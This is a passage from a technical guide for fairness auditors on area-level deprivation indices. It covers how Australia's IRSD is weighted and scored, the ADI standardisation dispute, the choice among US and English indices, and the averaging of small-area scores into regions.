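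An index's results depend on which variables are included as well as on the arithmetic. The ABS's *Socio-Economic Indexes for Areas (SEIFA), Australia methodology* (2023) states that the weights come from a consistent, data-driven method and are "not determined subjectively", which is true of the arithmetic. But suppose the invented census also included the share of residents who had recently arrived in the country, and this share had a correlation of 0.7 with poor English and 0.2 with each of the economic variables. All four variables would then have the same loading, 0.72, so poor English would no longer be the weakest, even though the residents had not changed.

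The IRSD has one variable about language and several about work and income, which tend to raise one another's weights. This choice of variables is reasonable for an index of socio-economic disadvantage, but an auditor should not assume that a low weight means a problem is minor.

### Calculating a score

For each area, the ABS multiplies every standardised variable by its weight and adds up the results:

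Z = Σ (L / √λ) × X

Here X is the area's standardised value for a variable, L is the variable's loading, λ (lambda) is the eigenvalue of the component, and Σ denotes the sum over all the variables. The direction of a principal component is arbitrary, so the ABS chooses the one that gives indicators of disadvantage negative loadings. A low Z therefore means more disadvantage.

These raw scores have an average of about zero and a standard deviation of √λ. The ABS rescales them to an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, which amounts to

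score = 1,000 + 100 × Z / √λ = 1,000 + 100 × Σ (L × X) / λ.

The published loadings are enough to work out how much each variable matters. The 2016 IRSD had 16 variables, and its first component explained 43% of their variance, so the eigenvalue was about 0.43 × 16 = 6.88 and its square root about 2.62. In the ABS's technical paper for that year, the loadings were −0.91 for low income, −0.79 for having no internet connection at home, and −0.30 for poor English.

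| 2016 variable | Loading | Change in raw score for a rise of one standard deviation | Change in IRSD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −0.91 | −0.91 / 2.62 = −0.35 | 100 × −0.91 / 6.88 = −13.2 |
| No internet at home | −0.79 | −0.79 / 2.62 = −0.30 | 100 × −0.79 / 6.88 = −11.5 |
| Poor English | −0.30 | −0.30 / 2.62 = −0.11 | 100 × −0.30 / 6.88 = −4.4 |

If an area is one standard deviation above average for low income and for homes without internet, two standard deviations above average for poor English, and average for the other 13 variables, its score is 1,000 − 13.2 − 11.5 − (2 × 4.4), or about 967.

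These changes assume that everything else stays the same, which is rarely true. An area with many poor households usually also has more unemployment and more people who left school early. Because a loading is a correlation, areas one standard deviation above average for low income scored about 91 points below average in 2016, using a straight-line fit. About 13 of those points came from the income variable itself, and the rest came from the disadvantages that accompany it. Areas one standard deviation above average for poor English scored about 30 points below average.

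The 2021 IRSD has 15 variables, and their squared loadings add up to an eigenvalue of about 5.6. The last column below shows each variable's squared loading, which is the share of that variable's variation between areas that the index captures.

| 2021 variable | Loading | Points lost for a rise of one standard deviation | Share of variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in low-income households | −0.87 | 16 | 76% |
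| Families with children under 15 and jobless parents | −0.78 | 14 | 61% |
| People who left school at Year 11 or earlier | −0.75 | 13 | 56% |
| Homes rented for under $250 a week | −0.71 | 13 | 50% |
| Unemployed people | −0.68 | 12 | 46% |
| Labourers | −0.68 | 12 | 46% |
| People under 70 who need help with everyday activities | −0.63 | 11 | 40% |
| One-parent families | −0.58 | 10 | 34% |
| Overcrowded homes | −0.51 | 9 | 26% |
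| Machinery operators and drivers | −0.51 | 9 | 26% |
| Separated or divorced people | −0.51 | 9 | 26% |
| People with no formal education | −0.47 | 8 | 22% |
| Low-skilled care and service workers | −0.45 | 8 | 20% |
| Homes without a car | −0.43 | 8 | 18% |
| People who do not speak English well | −0.35 | 6 | 12% |

An area one standard deviation above average on all 15 variables would score about 840.

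The ABS checks the finished scores by comparing them with those from the previous census, looking at how its four indexes correlate, and asking its own experts to review the results. In 2021, the comparison with 2016 found nothing that seemed unrealistic. These checks would probably catch a mistake in the calculation, but they don't test whether people are treated worst in low-scoring areas.

### What the weights mean for an auditor

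The first component explains 37% of the variance in the 2021 variables. If the 15 variables were unrelated, it would explain only about 7%, so different kinds of disadvantage in Australia tend to occur in the same areas. But the index still leaves out most of the variation between areas.

The index captures 76% of the variation in low income between areas, but only 12% of the variation in limited English proficiency. It is therefore much less useful to an auditor concerned with people who speak little English than to one concerned with poor households. Both figures describe areas, not individual applicants.

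Suppose a lender's model gives worse scores to people who make mistakes on an online form, and many of those people speak little English. If some live in suburbs with low IRSD scores and others in average ones, an audit by IRSD score splits them between the two area groups. The gap between the groups may then be small even if the model treats these applicants very badly. The auditor would do better to rank areas by the percentage of people who speak English poorly, which the census also records. The ABS suggests that simpler measures, such as income or employment status, may suit some analyses better than SEIFA.

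The poor English variable has long been close to the limit for inclusion. In 2016 it only just stayed in the IRSD, with a loading of −0.30, and the ABS dropped it from the IRSAD, where its loading was −0.23. In 2021 its IRSD loading was a little stronger, at −0.35, but at −0.21 it was again too weak for the IRSAD. An organisation that switched from the IRSD to the IRSAD, two official indexes with similar names, could therefore lose the only language variable without noticing.

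Including a variable in the index still matters for areas with extreme values. An area five standard deviations above average for poor English would lose about 31 points in 2021 from that variable alone, enough to drop it below many others near the middle of the scale.

A variable's meaning can depend on the other variables in the index. In the IRSD, not having a car at home is a sign of disadvantage, with a loading of −0.43. In the IRSAD, which includes professional jobs and high incomes, the loading was positive, at 0.24, before the ABS dropped the variable. It was probably positive because some well-paid people live near city centres, where they can manage without a car.

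Principal component analysis is still reasonable if low income, unemployment and early school leaving all reflect some broader disadvantage that the census cannot measure directly, because the variables most closely related to the rest are then the best evidence of it. The index therefore suits a government that wants to put a clinic where many problems coincide. Someone who wants to know whether a model harms people with one particular problem needs different weights or no index at all. Other published indices set their weights differently.

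### The missing internet question

The 2021 census no longer included a question on home internet connections, so the ABS lost one of the stronger variables in the IRSD. In its *2021 Census topics and data release plan*, the ABS explained that people increasingly used the internet on mobile devices outside the home. The consultancy .id regretted the decision in *Changes to topics in the 2021 Census*, reporting that 13.6% of households had no internet in 2016 and calling the question a solid indicator of disadvantage.

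Both positions are reasonable. The old question was becoming harder to interpret, because someone who relies on a phone may answer that the home has no connection and still be online all day. But a long loan application is harder to fill in on a phone than on a computer, and for an auditor of an online lender, poor internet access may be part of the harm. The 2021 IRSD can reflect internet access only indirectly, through income, schooling and the other variables.

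The share of variance that the index explains also fell, from 43% to 37%. Losing the internet question accounts for only a small part of this drop. In 2016 that variable contributed its squared loading, about 0.62, to the eigenvalue of 6.88. Without it, the old component would still have explained (6.88 − 0.62) / 15, or about 42%, of the variance of the other 15 variables, and a recalculated component would have explained at least as much.

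Most of the fall therefore came from weaker relationships among the remaining variables. The pandemic may have contributed, since Sydney and Melbourne were in lockdown on census night. A change in processing may also have contributed. In 2021 the ABS calculated the index from counts it had randomly altered for privacy, which tends to weaken correlations, but it found that the change had no significant effect on the results. The new figure is not unusual, since the IRSD explained 33% of the variance in 2001, 39% in 2006 and 44% in 2011.

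When the variables are less closely related, one of them can affect the scores more even though its loading is weaker. Between 2016 and 2021, the loading for low income weakened from −0.91 to −0.87, but a rise of one standard deviation in low income now lowers an area's score by about 16 points instead of 13, because the formula divides by the eigenvalue, which fell from about 6.9 to 5.6. An auditor who compares only the loadings would wrongly conclude that income now counts for less.

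The ABS says that removing a single variable will usually not have a large effect, because each index has so many. That is probably true of the ranking as a whole, but even a small effect could move an area across an auditor's cutoff if it was already close, particularly if many homes there had no internet but other signs of disadvantage were moderate.

### Why scores only rank areas

The ABS calls IRSD scores ordinal because they only rank areas. It set the average at 1,000 and the standard deviation at 100 for convenience, and 50 and 10 would have produced the same ranking.

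Areas with the same score can have different kinds of disadvantage. In 2016, an area one standard deviation above average for low income and average on everything else would have scored about 987. So would an area three standard deviations above average for poor English and average on everything else. Residents of the two areas have different problems, and a lender's model could treat them very differently.

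The scores are also unevenly spread. In 2021 they ranged from about 143 to 1,207, so the lowest area was more than eight standard deviations below the average and the highest only about two above it. Scores have an upper limit because no area can have fewer than zero unemployed people or overcrowded homes, but they can fall much further below the average.

Most areas score near the middle, where the ABS warns that scores differ little and the areas may not differ much. An auditor who divides areas at the median will put many similar places in different groups, so the gap between the groups may be small simply because they are so alike. An auditor who instead fits a straight line relating refusal rates to scores may get a result that depends heavily on a few extremely low-scoring areas.

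For most purposes the ABS recommends ranks, percentiles or deciles (ten equal groups of areas, ordered by score). Deciles avoid the problem of extreme scores, but the steps between them are not equal, because areas in the lowest decile differ far more from one another than areas in the fifth. Deciles also don't show the mix of problems behind each score, so an auditor who finds a gap should look at the individual variables for the areas concerned.

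### Comparing one census with another

The ABS warns that a score of 800 does not represent the same level of disadvantage in different census years. The variables, their weights and definitions, and the boundaries of some areas change between censuses. In 2021, for example, the ABS updated the dollar limits for low income and revised its classification of occupations.

Because its variables are standardised, the IRSD shows only whether an area is worse off than others in the same year. If unemployment fell by half in every area of Australia, the average and standard deviation would also fall by half, so each area's standardised value and score would stay the same. An area's score can fall while life there improves, if other areas improve faster.

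Changing the index between audits of the same model can make the results hard to compare. Suppose a lender's refusal rate was 10 percentage points higher in disadvantaged areas in 2019, according to the 2016 index, and 7 points higher in 2023, according to the 2021 index. The lender may have become fairer, but the 2021 index may also class different areas as disadvantaged. To check, the auditor can calculate the 2023 gap with each index. Any difference comes from the index, because the applications and the lender's decisions are the same.

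For comparisons over time, the ABS advises using deciles or percentiles instead of scores or ranks. This accounts for changes in the scale and in the number of areas, but not for changes in the variables. For example, an area could leave the lowest decile in 2021 because the ABS no longer counted its homes without internet.

### The index from the 2026 census

Australia held its latest census on 11 August 2026, but the new SEIFA will not appear until early to mid-2028, according to the ABS's *2026 Census product guide* (2026). Until then, auditors will have to use the 2021 scores, which by then will describe conditions more than six years old. A suburb that has gained a large housing estate or lost its main employer since 2021 may be in the wrong group.

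The internet question has not returned. An ABS spokesperson told the news site Crikey that the topic had strong public value but had rated lower than others, because rapid changes in technology made the answers less relevant and other data might meet the need. ACCAN, which represents Australian phone and internet customers, objected that national data on access and digital skills were critical for helping First Nations communities and people with disability. Other data may well exist, but the index could use them only if they covered every small area in the country.

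Two more of the IRSD's variables were at risk when the ABS, in its *2026 Census topic review* (2023), considered removing the question about motor vehicles and replacing the income question with government records. The ABS kept both questions. Its *Outcomes of the 2026 Census topic review* also lists spoken English, bedrooms, housing costs and the need for assistance among the topics that would not change. The ABS planned new answer categories for the question on labour force status, to match its regular employment survey, and gender-neutral terms for family relationships. These changes could slightly affect the variables for unemployment, jobless parents and one-parent families.

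*Variables by topic* (2026), the census dictionary the ABS published in July, includes proficiency in spoken English, so the variable will be available for the new IRSD. Whether it stays in the index will depend on its loading, which the ABS can calculate only after processing the census answers.

A bigger change may come from income data. In its *2026 Census topics and data release plan* (2025), the ABS promises "enriched income data sourced from administrative records". It has already linked 2021 census answers to tax and benefit records, and reported in *New Census insights on income in Australia using administrative data* that this allowed more accurate estimates of median income than the census question. The plan does not specify whether the IRSD will use such records. If the index does use them, its strongest variable will become more accurate but harder to compare with earlier years.

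The area boundaries will also change, because the ABS is moving to a new edition of its statistical geography. An organisation that stores only each customer's 2021 SA1 code may be unable to place every customer in a new area. If it keeps their addresses, it can look up both the old and new areas.

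## Choosing between published indices

Auditors outside Australia rarely need to build an index, because their country usually has one already. The United States has several, and they can give very different results. The widely used Area Deprivation Index (ADI) places nearly all of Washington, DC among the least deprived 30% of the United States. A recalculated version of the ADI places 16% of the city's neighbourhoods among roughly the most deprived 15%.

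### What the main indices contain

The American indices use the American Community Survey, which goes to a sample of households every year. Pooling five years of answers gives figures for small areas. England's index relies more on government records, such as benefit claims and hospital admissions.

| Index | Inputs | Smallest area | Weights | Edition | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area Deprivation Index (ADI) | 17 measures of income, education, work and housing | Block group (600 to 3,000 people) | Statistical, from the 1990 census | 2024 | Free with a login |
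| Social Deprivation Index (SDI) | Poverty, schooling, single parents, renting, overcrowding, no car, not working | Census tract (1,200 to 8,000 people) | Statistical, recalculated for each edition | 2022 | Free |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | 16 measures of income, household type, minority status, housing and transport | Census tract | Equal | 2022 | Free |
| English Indices of Deprivation | Seven "domains": income, employment, education, health, crime, housing and services, living environment | Lower-layer Super Output Area (about 1,500 people) | Set by experts | 2025 | Free |
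| Community Deprivation Index (CDI) | 18 measures, mostly the same as the ADI's | Block group | Statistical | 2025 | Published formula |

A University of Wisconsin team publishes the ADI on its Neighborhood Atlas website. Massachusetts's health data site announced the latest edition in *New maps and data for the 2024 Area Deprivation Index*. The SVI comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the English indices come from the housing ministry. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US health insurance programme for older people, built the CDI. Its *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) Community Deprivation Index (CDI) Calculation Specifications* (2025) gives the formula.

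The indices differ most in how they treat four subjects that auditors often care about.

| Index | Race | Language | Internet access | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADI | No | No | Homes without internet | No |
| SDI | No | No | No | No |
| SVI | Minority share of residents | People who speak little English | No | Disability; no health insurance |
| English indices | No | Adults who speak little English | Broadband speed | Illness, early death, emergency admissions |
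| CDI | No | No | Homes without high-speed internet | No health insurance |

The SDI omits race on statistical grounds rather than on principle. According to the Robert Graham Center's *Social deprivation index (SDI)* (2026), the centre started with 14 candidate measures, including the percentage of residents who are Black. It dropped that measure because it kept only those with a loading above 0.60, twice the ABS's limit.

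### When the index contains what the audit is about

An index that includes the outcome a model predicts can create a gap between areas even when poverty and that outcome are unrelated. Suppose four areas have equal populations, and two are poor and two are well off. In each pair, 20% of people are ill in one area and 10% in the other. Illness is unrelated to poverty here, since the average is 15% in both pairs. But an index that combines poverty and illness will rank the poor area with more illness as the most deprived and the well-off area with less illness as the least. A hospital model that predicted illness perfectly would show a 10-point gap in illness rates between those two areas, and an auditor might wrongly attribute it to poverty.

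An auditor who tests a hospital's model with the overall English index runs this risk. The ministry also publishes a separate score for each domain, so the auditor can use the income score alone.

Audits of mortgage lenders have a similar problem with the ADI and the CDI, which both include median home value. If a lender uses software to value houses, an auditor who groups areas by either index is partly grouping them by home value, which is what the software estimates. The valuations would differ between the groups even if they were all correct.

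An index that includes a protected attribute makes a gap in outcomes hard to interpret. An area's SVI rises with its share of minority residents, but also with its shares of poor people, disabled people, children and people aged 65 or older. If a lender refuses more applicants from high-SVI areas, the auditor cannot tell which of these characteristics account for the difference. Comparing only white applicants would not rule out the area's racial make-up, because those in high-SVI areas would still tend to have more minority neighbours. It is better to choose an index without race and record each area's racial make-up separately.

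The index of concentration at the extremes combines race and income on purpose, to measure segregation. In the version that Foryciarz and colleagues use, an area's score is

(A − P) / T

where A is the number of affluent white residents, P is the number of low-income non-white residents and T is the total population. An area of 1,000 people with 300 in the first group and 100 in the second scores 0.2. A score of zero can mean that the two groups are the same size or that neither lives there. In their data, areas near zero had SDI scores across the entire range, even though the two indices are closely correlated overall. Foryciarz and colleagues therefore see a case for using both.

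### Three ways to set the weights

The SDI and the CDI take their weights from the data, as the IRSD does, so they share its weakness on problems like poor English. But nobody can adjust a weight to favour a particular place.

The SVI gives each tract a percentile rank on each of 16 measures and adds up the ranks, so every measure has the same weight. Anyone can check the result in a spreadsheet, and no problem is left out because its geographic pattern is unusual. However, a subject's weight depends on how many measures cover it. Five of the 16 concern housing and transport and only one concerns race, so housing and transport together count five times as much as race. The index also includes both children and older people. Areas with many children often have few older people, and vice versa, so the two measures partly cancel out.

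In the English indices, experts chose the weights: 22.5% each for income and employment, 13.5% each for education and health, and about 9.3% for each of the other three domains. The weights are a judgement, and nobody can prove that income deserves 22.5% rather than 20%, but they are public, so a critic can recalculate the index with different ones.

The English method also stops a good result in one domain from fully cancelling a bad result in another. It converts each area's rank in a domain to a score between 0 and 100:

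E = −23 × ln(1 − R × (1 − e^(−100/23)))

Here R runs from 0 for the least deprived area to 1 for the most deprived. An area in the middle (R = 0.5) scores only about 16, one at R = 0.9 scores 50, and the most deprived scores 100. If there were just two equally weighted domains, an area that was the most deprived in one and the least deprived in the other would score 50, while an area in the middle of both would score 16. The two areas would tie if the ministry averaged plain ranks. This scoring makes the English indices more useful than the SVI for finding places with one severe problem.

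### The dispute over the ADI

Gopal Singh, a health researcher, published the original ADI in 2003, using principal component analysis of 1990 census tract data to weight 17 measures. The Wisconsin team later applied Singh's weights to newer data for block groups. Critics noticed that poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities came out as advantaged, and concluded that the team had not standardised the variables, as Singh's weights required. The team seemed to have multiplied the weights by the raw figures, some of them in dollars.

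An invented index with two variables gives the poverty rate a weight of 0.10 and median home value a weight of −0.07, so a higher score means more deprivation. Across all areas, the poverty rate averages 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and median home value averages $250,000, with a standard deviation of $200,000.

| | Rural area | City area |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 10% | 40% |
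| Median home value | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Score from raw figures | 0.10 × 10 − 0.07 × 150,000 = −10,499 | 0.10 × 40 − 0.07 × 350,000 = −24,496 |
| Poverty rate, standardised | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Home value, standardised | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score from standardised figures | −0.05 + 0.035 = −0.015 | 0.25 − 0.035 = 0.215 |

The raw scores make the rural area look much more deprived, although the city area has four times its poverty rate. A $43 difference in home values offsets a difference of 30 percentage points in poverty. The ranking also depends on the units. If home values were in millions of dollars, the raw scores would be about 0.99 for the rural area and 3.98 for the city area, and the city area would rank as more deprived. Standardising the variables solves this problem by removing the units.

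Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, tested whether the published index had been built from raw figures rather than standardised ones. Petterson used Singh's weights to calculate scores for 236,136 block groups both ways. The percentiles from the raw figures correlated with the published ones at more than 0.9999 and never differed from them by more than one point. The standardised version correlated with the published index at only 0.72. The Wisconsin team that produces the index has not released its code, but it is hard to explain such a close match unless the team used raw figures.

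When Petterson set every measure to its 85th-percentile value, income and home value together made up 98.8% of the raw score, and the 13 measures not in dollars made up less than 0.01%. These percentages describe the size of the score, not necessarily the variation between areas. More convincingly, an index made from income and home value alone correlated with the published one at 0.999995. The published index is therefore in effect a weighted average of these two measures. Home value matters more: its correlation with the published ranks is −0.98, against −0.77 for income.

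The rebuild used the share of homes without a telephone, which the Wisconsin team had by then replaced with the share without internet, yet the two sets of scores still matched. This supports the conclusion above, since an auditor who chose the ADI because it covers internet access would gain almost nothing from that coverage.

Median home value is a particularly weak measure in areas where most people rent, because it covers only homes whose owners live in them. In the tenth of block groups with the fewest homeowners, the average poverty rate was 21%, yet median home values averaged about $350,000, above the national average of $291,000. The home value estimates for these block groups are also imprecise, with an average margin of error of more than $105,000.

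The choice of index version greatly changes which places count as deprived. The table shows the share of block groups at or above the 85th percentile nationally, which one Medicare programme uses as its cutoff.

| | Published ADI | Standardised ADI |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 0% | 16% |
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

Nationally, only 54% of the block groups above the cutoff on the standardised version were also above it on the published version. A California lender using the published version's cutoff would have almost nobody in its disadvantaged group. A national lender would mostly be comparing areas where houses are cheap, many of them in the South and Midwest, with all other areas.

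### The reply and the revision

Three members of the Wisconsin team, Powell, Sheehy and Kind, defended the index in July 2023, mainly by citing its record in research. *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*, from the Center for Health Disparities Research, reports nearly 1,500 independent publications linking the index to health outcomes ("social exposome" means the social conditions a person lives in). According to the Neighborhood Atlas, more than 2,500 papers now use the index. In a passage that Petterson quotes, the three called their critics' statements "opinions without a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution".

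This record shows that the ADI predicts health, which the critics do not deny. Petterson replies that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation would do so, because the measures are closely related. Petterson also quotes two other critics, who recommended that every study using the Atlas's scores be read as a study of home values. That would include Tang and colleagues' comparison of breast-screening ages, if their scores came from the Atlas.

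More recent evidence favours Singh's design. The Census Bureau (2026) linked health records to its own data and compared eight area measures. All of them predicted health to some degree, and Singh's version of the ADI was the most consistent across conditions, populations and places. This is a good reason to use Singh's measures and weights, but it doesn't justify applying the weights to raw dollars. An index that predicts illness well also isn't necessarily a good way to group loan applicants.

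Petterson worked at the Robert Graham Center and co-wrote the research behind the SDI, a rival index, so is not a neutral party. But the rebuild uses public data that anyone can check, and others have since reached the same view of the problem. *National Neighborhood Data Archive (NaNDA)* (Rollings, Melendez and colleagues, 2024) provides standardised versions of the 2015, 2020 and 2022 ADI for every block group. Stanford's *Reproducible Area Deprivation Index (ReADI)* also corrects the scaling.

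The Wisconsin team released a new version of the ADI ten days before its reply appeared. The new version addressed a different problem, the small survey samples in block groups, by using "shrinkage", which typically moves an uncertain figure towards a more reliable one, such as the figure for a larger area. The team said rankings would change very little, but Petterson found that 89% of block groups changed percentile and about a fifth moved by ten points or more. The new version still correlated at −0.94 with home values, and its correlation with the standardised ADI fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68.

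Stanford also objects that the Atlas still applies weights from 1990 to new data. This seems to matter much less, because when Petterson recalculated the weights from 2020 figures, the standardised scores correlated at 0.988 with those based on Singh's old weights.

### The ADI in federal payments

The dispute affects healthcare payments as well as research. CMS (2022) adopted the ADI for advance payments to some accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals jointly responsible for the cost of their patients' care. Organisations receive more if more of their patients live in deprived areas or have low incomes.

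CMS (2026) proposed in July 2026 to stop using the ADI in these payments from 2028, citing "methodological issues". The new formula would pay $45 a quarter for each patient who meets Medicare's low-income criteria or lives in a rural county, and $25 for anyone else. Anyone who cites the programme as an endorsement of the ADI should check whether the change went through in the final rule for the 2027 fee schedule, which CMS issued on 4 November 2026.

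ACO REACH, another programme that pays accountable care organisations, had already replaced the blend of national and state ADI rankings it used in 2024 with a new measure for 2025, AJMC (2024) reported. The new measure was the CDI, which Robst, Cogburn and colleagues present in *The Development of the Community Deprivation Index* as a response to concerns about the ADI's method. CMS has since adopted the CDI for TEAM, a programme that pays hospitals for surgery and the care that follows. Living in an area above the 80th CDI percentile is one of three ways a TEAM patient can qualify for an adjustment to the hospital's payment.

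The CDI keeps most of the ADI's measures but standardises them before calculating and applying the weights. It also applies shrinkage, replacing each block group's figure with a weighted average of that figure and the surrounding tract's. An auditor who wants the ADI's range of measures will get more of that range from the CDI or from Rollings and colleagues' files than from the Atlas.

### Checks before adopting an index

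The ADI's problem went unnoticed through hundreds of studies, but an auditor could have found it in an afternoon. These checks need only the index and the census figures behind it:

- Calculate the correlation between the index and each of its inputs. If one is above about 0.95, the index is close to being that input under another name.
- Look up some places whose circumstances are well known. If a city's poorest districts rank among the most advantaged in the country, find out why before going further.
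- Count how many people in the audit would fall in the disadvantaged group. If there are too few, a ranking within each state may help, and the Atlas publishes one. But "disadvantaged" then means disadvantaged for that state.
- Compare the list of inputs with the outcome the model predicts, the data it uses and the protected attributes under study.
- Check that the index exists for the areas in the organisation's records. The Atlas warns against linking ADI scores to five-digit ZIP codes or census tracts.
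- Check that the dates suit the outcome. Foryciarz and colleagues point out that kidney disease develops slowly, so conditions decades ago may matter, while current access to care may matter more in its later stages.
- Save the file and note its version, since a revision can move many areas.

The last check is to repeat the audit with a second index. In an invented example, each of the two indices classes 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants as disadvantaged.

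| | Applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged on both indices | 120 | 36 |
| Disadvantaged on the first only | 80 | 10 |
| Disadvantaged on the second only | 80 | 24 |
| Disadvantaged on neither | 720 | 90 |

By the first index, the lender refuses 23% of disadvantaged applicants and 14% of the rest, a gap of about 9 points. By the second, it refuses 30% and 12.5%, a gap of 17.5 points. The difference comes from the two middle rows, which cover applicants whom only one index counts as disadvantaged. The lender refuses 12.5% of those counted only by the first index, the same rate as for people on neither list, but 30% of those counted only by the second. If the first index mostly picks out areas with cheap houses and the second picks out areas with high poverty, these results suggest that the model treats applicants from high-poverty areas worse than those from areas with cheap houses.

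The second index should differ from the first in its measures or its method. Two standardised versions of the ADI with weights from different decades would nearly always agree, so their agreement would prove little. As with the choice of group, the auditor should name the main index before seeing any results, then report the gap measured with each index.

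## Combining small-area scores into larger regions

An index's areas may be much smaller than those in the audited organisation's records. SA1s average about 400 residents, but a lender may have kept only applicants' postcodes, and a hospital may release nothing finer than a county to protect patients' privacy. The auditor then has to combine many small-area scores into one figure for each postcode or county. Auditors with full addresses should skip this step, because the ABS recommends attaching scores to people at the smallest level possible.

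In Australia, the ABS already publishes IRSD scores for SA2s (about 10,000 people each), council areas, suburbs and postal areas, which approximate postcodes. It does not publish them for SA4s, which usually have between 100,000 and 500,000 people, so Coston and colleagues averaged the scores of smaller areas to get SA4 scores for their lending study.

### The population-weighted average

The ABS calculates a larger area's score as an average in which each SA1 counts in proportion to its residents:

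regional score = Σ (s × p) / Σ p

Here s is an SA1's score and p is its population. Both sums leave out any SA1 that has no score.

In an invented example, every small area in region A scores 930, while region B has three small areas with very different scores.

| Small area in region B | Residents | Score | Residents × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 700 | 280,000 |
| Second | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
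| Third | 700 | 1,050 | 735,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 1,515,000 |

Region B's weighted score is 1,515,000 / 1,600, or 947, so region A ranks as more disadvantaged. With a plain average of B's three scores, which is 917, region B would rank as more disadvantaged instead, so the ranking depends on the choice of weights.

Population weights suit an audit of people better because they describe the surroundings of the average resident rather than the average small area. However, a lender's applicants may be distributed across a region differently from its residents. If most applicants from region B live in the area scoring 1,050, the regional score of 947 is too low for them, and an auditor who knows only the region cannot detect this.

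Neither average reveals that a quarter of region B's residents live in an area scoring 700, far below anywhere in region A.

### Coverage

Suppose region B also has a fourth area, with 200 residents and no score, perhaps because most of them live in a nursing home. The formula leaves this area out of both sums, so region B still scores 947. But the score now covers only 1,600 of the region's 1,800 residents, or 89%.

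An auditor could easily make the mistake of dividing by all 1,800 residents, which gives 842, as if the fourth area had scored zero. In the glossary to its 2016 indexes, part of *Census of Population and Housing* (2018), the Australian Bureau of Statistics told users to divide by "the total number of people within the larger area". Its 2021 technical paper specifies that this total should include only people in SA1s that have a score.

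Region B would fall below region A only if the unscored fourth area would have scored under 795, since (1,515,000 + 200 × 795) / 1,800 = 930. That is about two standard deviations below the average SA1, so the missing area is unlikely to change the ranking. If it had 1,600 residents instead of 200, coverage would be 50%, and any score under 913 would reverse the ranking.

The ABS publishes the share of each larger area's population that lives in excluded SA1s. Coverage is one minus that share, so an auditor can report it without extra data.

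### Averaging in two stages

An auditor may want to combine SA2 scores into a score for a larger region. This gives the same answer as starting from the SA1 scores, but only with the right weights.

Suppose region B's first two areas form one SA2, and its third area and the unscored one form another. The first SA2 scores 780,000 / 900, or 867, and the second scores 1,050.

| Weights for the two SA2s | Regional score |
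|---|---|
| Scored populations (900 and 700) | 947 |
| Total populations (900 and 900) | 958 |

The first stage divided each SA2's sum by its scored population, so only multiplying by that same population restores the sum. An auditor who has only total populations can multiply each SA2's total by its coverage to get the scored population.

### Why the averages have a different scale

The ABS does not rescale regional averages to the mean of 1,000 and standard deviation of 100 that it uses for SA1s. The mean shifts because each region counts once, however many SA1s it contains. For example, if sparsely populated regions tend to be more disadvantaged, the mean of the regional scores will be below 1,000.

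The standard deviation shrinks because high and low scores within a region partly cancel out. If regions all have n small areas of equal population, the standard deviation of their averages is

100 × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

where r is the correlation between the scores of two small areas in the same region. An SA2 has about 25 SA1s. If neighbouring areas had nothing in common (r = 0), the standard deviation of SA2 scores would be 20. With r = 0.3 it would be 57. In an SA4 of 750 SA1s, many of the areas are far apart, so r is probably lower, and with r = 0.1 the standard deviation would be 32.

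A score of 900 is therefore one standard deviation below average for an SA1, but would be about three below for an SA4 in this example. Deciles also depend on the type of area being ranked. A council area in the lowest decile is among the lowest tenth of council areas, but many of its SA1s may be in much higher deciles.

As the averages get closer together, they become less useful for telling regions apart. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *SEIFA Technical Paper* for the 2011 census warns that aggregated scores become less meaningful as areas get larger. The National Centre for Pastoral Research combines SA1 scores into scores for Catholic parishes, but its *SEIFA 2021 Background Information* (2024) says it stopped calculating them for whole dioceses because too little variation remained.

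### Averaging scores or recalculating the index

An auditor could instead calculate an index from census counts for the whole region. The simplest version keeps the ABS's weights and replaces only the percentages with the region's own. Because the IRSD is a weighted sum, taking a population-weighted average of the scores gives the same result as putting population-weighted average percentages into the formula. But those averages can differ from the region's actual percentages.

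Suppose two areas each have 400 residents. In the first, 20 of the 100 people in the labour force are unemployed (20%). In the second, 15 of 300 are (5%). The population-weighted average of the two rates is 12.5%, but the region's unemployment rate is 8.75%, because 35 of the 400 people in its labour force are unemployed. The weighted average better suits an audit concerned with people's surroundings, because it measures the unemployment rate in the average resident's area rather than in the regional job market.

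A full recalculation would also standardise the percentages across regions and rerun the principal component analysis. The weights would change, because two problems that seldom occur in the same street may often occur in the same region. The new index would therefore define disadvantage differently. The ABS's averages keep the definition fixed, so they are the better default, though a recalculated index could serve as the second index in a check. One clear advantage of recalculation is that regional totals can include people whose SA1 is too small to have its own score.

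Some publishers also score larger regions, so auditors don't have to choose how to combine small-area scores. The Robert Graham Center, for example, publishes its Social Deprivation Index for counties and ZIP-code areas as well as census tracts.

### Why percentiles are harder to average

The ABS recommends percentiles for most purposes, so an auditor might be tempted to average those instead. Two more invented regions each have two equally populated areas.

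| | Region C | Region D |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles of the two areas | 1 and 61 | 30 and 30 |
| Average percentile | 31 | 30 |
| Scores of the two areas | 600 and 1,030 | 960 and 960 |
| Average score | 815 | 960 |

Region D looks slightly more disadvantaged by average percentile, but region C looks far more disadvantaged by average score. In this example, the score rises by 360 points from the first percentile to the thirtieth, but by only 70 from the thirtieth to the sixty-first. Averaging percentiles treats these two steps as nearly the same size, so it discards most of the information about how extreme the first area's score is.

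To find a region's percentile, it is safer to average its areas' scores and then rank the regions against each other than to average the areas' percentiles. Averaged percentiles cluster near the middle, so a region whose areas average the thirtieth percentile could easily be among the lowest tenth of regions.

This advice is awkward because IRSD scores only rank areas, while averaging them assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale. If very low scores exaggerate how badly off an area is, they also pull down the average of any region that contains such an area. Averaging is a convention, so an auditor should check whether the finding holds under another method of combining scores.

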